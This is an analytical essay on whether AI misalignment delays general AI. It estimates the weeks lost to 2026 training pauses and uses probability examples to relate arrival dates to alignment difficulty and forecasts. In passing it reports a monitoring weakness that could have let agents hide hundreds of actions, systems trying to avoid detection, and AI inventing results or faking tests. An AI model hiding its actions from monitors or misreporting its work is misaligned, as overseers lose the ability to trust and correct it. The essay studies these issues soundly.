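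Amodei calls embedded evaluators, outside experts with employee-like access to a company, the key step for verifying commitments to slow down. Altman had promised "employee level" access, but OpenAI's pilot programme appears much more restrictive, according to MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In October, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during an earlier pilot review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

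Other critics accept that the pauses happened but think they were far too short. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group whose worked example Gan used, argues that safety needs years rather than weeks. Amodei's reasoning partly supports Lifland. Six weeks is about 12% of one year, and Amodei wrote in September that "an extra year or two" before models reached critical capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

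Amodei hopes that Anthropic's good practices will spread to competitors in a "race to the top", but Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate. He accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, but says that at other times it doesn't.

If these critics are right about how much work alignment needs, the short pauses are evidence against the strong version of the claim, because the developers knew their systems were misaligned and resumed before anyone had solved the problem. A defender could reply that none of these systems was general AI, and that boards and governments would demand more from one that was. That may be true, but the 2026 record contains no example of a company waiting years.

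### How much delay there was in total

The delays add up to a misleading total of about nine months: the two-week pause, up to six weeks for the largest run, 11 days in September, up to seven weeks for GPT-6.1, six weeks of postponed pretraining and about four months for Mythos. OpenAI's two-week pause probably fell within the hold on its largest run, so the total counts those weeks twice. It also includes the Mythos delay, which was probably about misuse.

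Developers can also sometimes recover part of the time lost to a delay. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei says will make up for some of the delay but far from all of it. Engineers can use a pause to prepare data or fix software when they would otherwise have had to stop later to do it. A delayed release needn't delay the next model, since one team can work on a successor while another tests the finished system.

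Delays at different companies can't be added because general AI arrives as soon as one company builds and deploys it. If company i would have got there in year Dᵢ and misalignment delays it by dᵢ, the date of arrival is

min(D₁ + d₁, D₂ + d₂, …).

For example, suppose OpenAI would deploy general AI on June 1, 2029 and Google on August 1. If OpenAI is delayed by six weeks, general AI arrives six weeks late. If OpenAI is delayed by six months, Google deploys first and general AI arrives only two months late.

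The following rough estimates include only delays that misalignment might have caused, and they leave out the continuing costs of monitoring and documentation.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2 weeks | 14 weeks |
| Anthropic | None | 6 weeks, or more if it extends the delay |
| General AI from any developer | None | 14 weeks |

OpenAI's low estimate starts from the 25 days of its two general training pauses and assumes that other work made up for about half of that time. Its high estimate adds a six-week hold on the largest run, the 11 days in September and a seven-week wait for a new flagship, assuming that these delays did not overlap and that none of the lost time was made up. Anthropic's low estimate assumes that weight security was the only reason for its postponement, and its high estimate attributes the whole delay to alignment.

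For the industry, the delay is zero if a developer that lost no time would have reached general AI first anyway. It is 14 weeks only if OpenAI was at least 14 weeks ahead of every other developer and made up none of the lost time. A few weeks seems most likely, because the leading developers are close together and much of the work continued.

Delay here means arriving later than general AI would have under 2026 conditions with better-aligned systems, not later than older forecasts predicted. Tech Trenches cites METR's finding that capability on well-specified tasks at Anthropic was improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. At double speed, a year's progress takes 26 weeks. A company that then lost six weeks would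 finish 20 weeks ahead of its old schedule, but six weeks later than it could have.

Such delays could add up. If general AI is eight model generations away and misalignment delays each generation by six weeks, general AI would arrive about 11 months late. Better tools could shorten the interruptions. According to IT之家, OpenAI has built a control room that can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of a command, which might let the company stop one dangerous run while the others continue. The 11-month estimate also depends on every leading developer accepting the same delay, because a rival that lost only one week per generation would lose less than two months.

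## Whether arrival dates and difficulty estimates move together

If misalignment delays general AI, people who come to think alignment is harder should also expect later deployment. If deployment comes early, they should think alignment was probably easier than they had feared. How far they should adjust depends on how strongly alignment's difficulty affects the deployment date.

### How much an arrival date reveals

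Suppose easy and hard alignment are equally likely, and the probability that somebody deploys general AI by 2030 is 50% if alignment is easy and 20% if it is hard. (These figures are invented.) In 200 possible worlds, half with easy alignment and half with hard, companies would be using general AI by 2030 in 50 of the easy worlds and 20 of the hard ones. Seeing deployment by 2030 would therefore lower the probability that alignment is hard from 50% to 20/70, or about 29%. If 2030 passed without deployment, the probability would rise to 80/130, or about 62%.

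Now suppose the difficulty hardly affects customers and developers, so that the chance of deployment by 2030 is still 45% if alignment is hard. Early deployment then lowers the probability of hard alignment only to 45/95, or about 47%, so someone who saw general AI go on sale in 2029 would learn almost nothing about how hard alignment is.

In general, if h is the starting probability that alignment is hard, q the chance of early deployment if it is hard, and r the chance if it is easy, then the probability of hard alignment after early deployment is

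hq / (hq + (1 − h)r).

The table keeps h and r at 50% and varies q.

| Chance of deployment by 2030 if alignment is hard | Chance that alignment is hard, after deployment by 2030 | Chance that alignment is hard, after no deployment by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 67% |
| 20% | 29% | 62% |
| 45% | 47% | 52% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 55% | 44% |

The top row shows the strong version of the claim, for an alignment problem too hard to solve by 2030. In the bottom row, harder alignment makes general AI arrive earlier, as can happen in Fudenberg and Koh's model when firms abandon pacing and race.

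News about alignment can also change a forecast of when general AI will be deployed. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of deployment by 2030 at 50% if alignment is not hard and 20% if it is. If a bad accident raises their probability of hard alignment from 50% to 80%, their overall probability of deployment by 2030 should fall from 35% to 26%. If they had put the chance under hard alignment at 45% instead of 20%, the same accident should lower their overall probability only from 47.5% to 46%.

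General AI might be missing in 2030 because nobody has built it or because somebody has built it and nobody will deploy it, and the second would be much stronger evidence of hard alignment. Suppose developers have built it by then in 60 of the 100 easy worlds and 60 of the 100 hard ones, and have deployed it in 50 and 20 of them, as before. If nobody has built it, the probability of hard alignment stays at 50%. If somebody has built it and nobody will deploy it, the probability rises to 80%, because 40 of the 50 worlds where that happens are hard ones.

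### Causes that dates and difficulty could share

Even if hard alignment and late arrival were correlated, the difficulty might not have caused the delay. AI research in general might yield little for the effort, perhaps because small experiments are a poor guide to large systems and theory doesn't help much. Capability and alignment would then both take a long time.

Arrival dates and alignment difficulty can rise together even when hard alignment causes no delay. Suppose that with productive research, general AI takes five years and alignment takes four. If research is half as productive, they take ten and eight years. Alignment is harder in the second case and general AI arrives five years later, but researchers finish the alignment work first in both cases, so it never holds up deployment.

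This common cause may be weaker than it looks, because alignment research is usually harder to check than capability research, especially when the systems under study try to avoid detection. Capability research could therefore become much more productive while alignment research stays slow.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, suggests the training method as another common cause. Developers now begin by training models on human writing, which gives them a deep understanding of human values and may make it fairly easy to train them to act on those values. It would probably be harder to instil human goals in an AI that had learned from scratch to win strategy games such as StarCraft. If general AI comes soon, it will probably come from today's methods, so early arrival would go with easy alignment even if no customer or regulator ever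 objected to a misaligned system.

Fast progress could instead go with hard alignment if intelligence has a small, simple core that researchers could work out largely from first principles. Once they found it, capability could jump, and alignment methods developed on weaker systems might stop working, much as Soares expects.

A link between hard alignment and early arrival could hide a real delay. Suppose that if there is a simple core, alignment is hard, systems become capable enough in 2029, and misalignment holds up deployment until 2031. If there is no simple core, alignment is easy, and capable systems arrive in 2036 and are deployed at once. Hard alignment then coincides with earlier deployment, even though it causes a two-year delay.

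A correlation of either sign is therefore weak evidence about cause. The steps by which hard alignment might cause delay are more informative, such as whether a customer pays less for the worse-aligned of two equally capable systems, or whether a developer would have released a model if it had followed instructions.

### Speed of takeoff and date of arrival

People usually raise the arguments about research productivity and a simple core when they discuss takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Takeoff speed is separate from when AI reaches human ability. AI might take over almost all work within a few years and then stall until someone found a new method. Or rising costs might make progress very slow for decades, after which the first general system could improve itself rapidly.

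The argument about unproductive research also applies fairly well to arrival dates, since research that yields little for the effort would slow progress both before and after AI reached human level. Forethought similarly argues that if each improvement in intelligence is harder or more expensive, general AI arrives later and takeoff is slower. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* also predicts that long timelines will go with slow takeoff, because a later date implies more gradual improvement from today's abilities.

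*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* gives a reason why early arrival could instead mean a slower takeoff. Developers may have less spare computing power now than they will later, so they would have little unused hardware on which to run a new method found today. If they made the same discovery after the supply of chips had grown greatly, capability might rise suddenly.

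The simple-core argument applies poorly to arrival dates. A simple core would explain why progress was sudden once somebody found it, but that could happen in 2028 or in 2060. If nobody found it until 2060, hard alignment and fast takeoff would accompany late arrival.

### Hard in itself or hard in the time available

People who say that alignment is "harder" when takeoff is fast could mean only that researchers would have less time to solve the same problem. They could also mean that the problem would be intrinsically more difficult, because a sudden jump in capability would break the available methods and create more work.

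Early deployment can lower the probability that alignment is intrinsically hard while raising the probability that it is unsolved at deployment. In the earlier example, early deployment lowers the probability of hard alignment to 29%. Suppose researchers have a 90% chance of solving an easy problem by 2030 and a 100% chance by 2040, while the chances for a hard problem are 10% and 60%. Suppose also that general AI is deployed in 2040 if it is not deployed in 2030, and that the deployment date does not change these chances.

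| | General AI in 2030 | General AI in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that alignment is hard | 29% | 62% |
| Chance that nobody has solved it | 33% | 25% |

A person could therefore accept that hard alignment causes delay and still be more frightened by an early date. Forethought similarly thinks today's methods might be unusually safe, but still expects an AI takeover to be less likely on longer timelines, because more people will have worked on the problem and institutions will have had more time to prepare.

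Policy could also link alignment difficulty to the arrival date. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* favours a global moratorium when alignment is very hard and capable systems are less than about 20 years away. If governments took that advice, very hard alignment would coincide with late deployment. But it also favours a moratorium when timelines are extremely short and alignment is easier, because of dangers such as misuse. That pause would delay general AI but would not be evidence that alignment was hard.

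### What forecasts assume about delay

Many forecasts can't show whether people expect misalignment to delay general AI, because they exclude part of any such delay. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) estimates when companies will have an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The dates assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible.

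The three forecasters work at the AI Futures Project. Its earlier documents implied that its dates allowed for slowdowns with non-technical causes, but the forecasters hadn't thought much about such slowdowns, and some had assumed there would be none. They now exclude all such slowdowns, including any caused by government intervention. A developer's decision to hold back a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, therefore doesn't affect the forecast.

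A forecast that assumes nobody slows down can miss the effect of alignment difficulty on arrival dates. Suppose an automated coder has a 60% chance of arriving by a certain date if nobody slows down, and a 10% chance if developers or governments do. The chance that they slow down is 20% if alignment turns out to be easy and 50% if it turns out to be hard. The chance of meeting the date is then 50% with easy alignment and 35% with hard alignment, but the published forecast would be 60% in both cases.

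The August forecasts do include some of the technical cost of misalignment. One method starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Engineers gain less if they have to check for invented results or faked tests, so today's uplift already reflects today's alignment problems. The forecasters assume that uplift minus one keeps doubling at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The wait is then

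5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months,

which puts the automated coder at about May 2028.

These inputs are uncertain. Anthropic's staff estimated an average uplift of 4 in an April survey, but Kokotajlo suspects they exaggerate. He treats the 1.04 from a METR study as something like a lower bound.

Brendan Halstead considers it plausible that alignment and sound judgement will become the bottleneck for an automated coder. The uplift trend already reflects past problems with both. But if technical skill is of little use without them, and they improve more slowly, uplift could start to grow more slowly too. If its doubling time rose from five months to ten once uplift reached 5, the automated coder would take about 32 months instead of 21, an 11-month delay even though no company had chosen to slow down.

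Halstead lowered the model's probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. He treats the difficulty of alignment as a possible cause of delay, but it was one of several reasons he listed for adjusting the model, some of which point to an earlier date. He didn't say how much weight he gave it, so the change doesn't show how much delay he expects from alignment.

By November, the group was forecasting much earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given this milestone only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the forecasters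 also saw a 35–65% chance that an AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

The forecasters changed their dates mainly because METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. That finding concerns capability, so the new dates don't imply that they now think alignment is easier. They are calling for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. If developers agreed, the forecasters' alarm would help delay general AI past the dates they published.

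Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and notes that it would arrive later if companies or governments slowed or paused development. He also expects that such researchers, left to improve AI by themselves, would probably produce increasingly misaligned systems while development continued at full speed.

Ramez Naam thinks these forecasts overestimate what AI can do in real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a program can grade. According to Naam, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. His data come from OpenAI and Google, while METR studied Anthropic, so both could be right about the companies they cover. Unreliable agents could explain part of the gap Naam describes,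 but so could missing skills.

### Comparing what forecasters believe

Among the people most worried about AI, short timelines and fear of misalignment currently seem to go together. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that their warnings became much more urgent within a few weeks, and that METR's report was the most influential new evidence. Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher and OpenAI board member, said there was a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government.

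People who came to expect general AI sooner had reason to think failure more likely, however hard alignment is, because less time remained to solve it. Their pessimism is therefore weak evidence against the claim that hard alignment means late arrival. They also belong to a small community and read the same evidence, so their opinions are not independent.

A survey that asked people only for a date and a difficulty could also mislead because people who think alignment is hard may also think AI progress is fast. Suppose Anna thinks progress is fast and alignment is hard, and expects general AI in 2029. Ben thinks progress is slow and alignment is easy, and expects it in 2045. In their answers, hard alignment goes with early arrival. Yet both might believe that difficulty causes delay. Anna might say that general AI would come one year earlier, in 2028, if alignment were easy, and Ben that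 it would come three years later, in 2048, if alignment were hard.

Researchers would learn more by asking each person for two dates, one if alignment takes little work and one if it takes a great deal. The questions would have to let people allow for pauses and ask about deployment, since a date for building the system could leave out the delay. They would also have to tell people to assume that AI research is equally productive overall in both cases. Otherwise, someone might give a later date for hard alignment only because they expected all AI research to be slow in that case.
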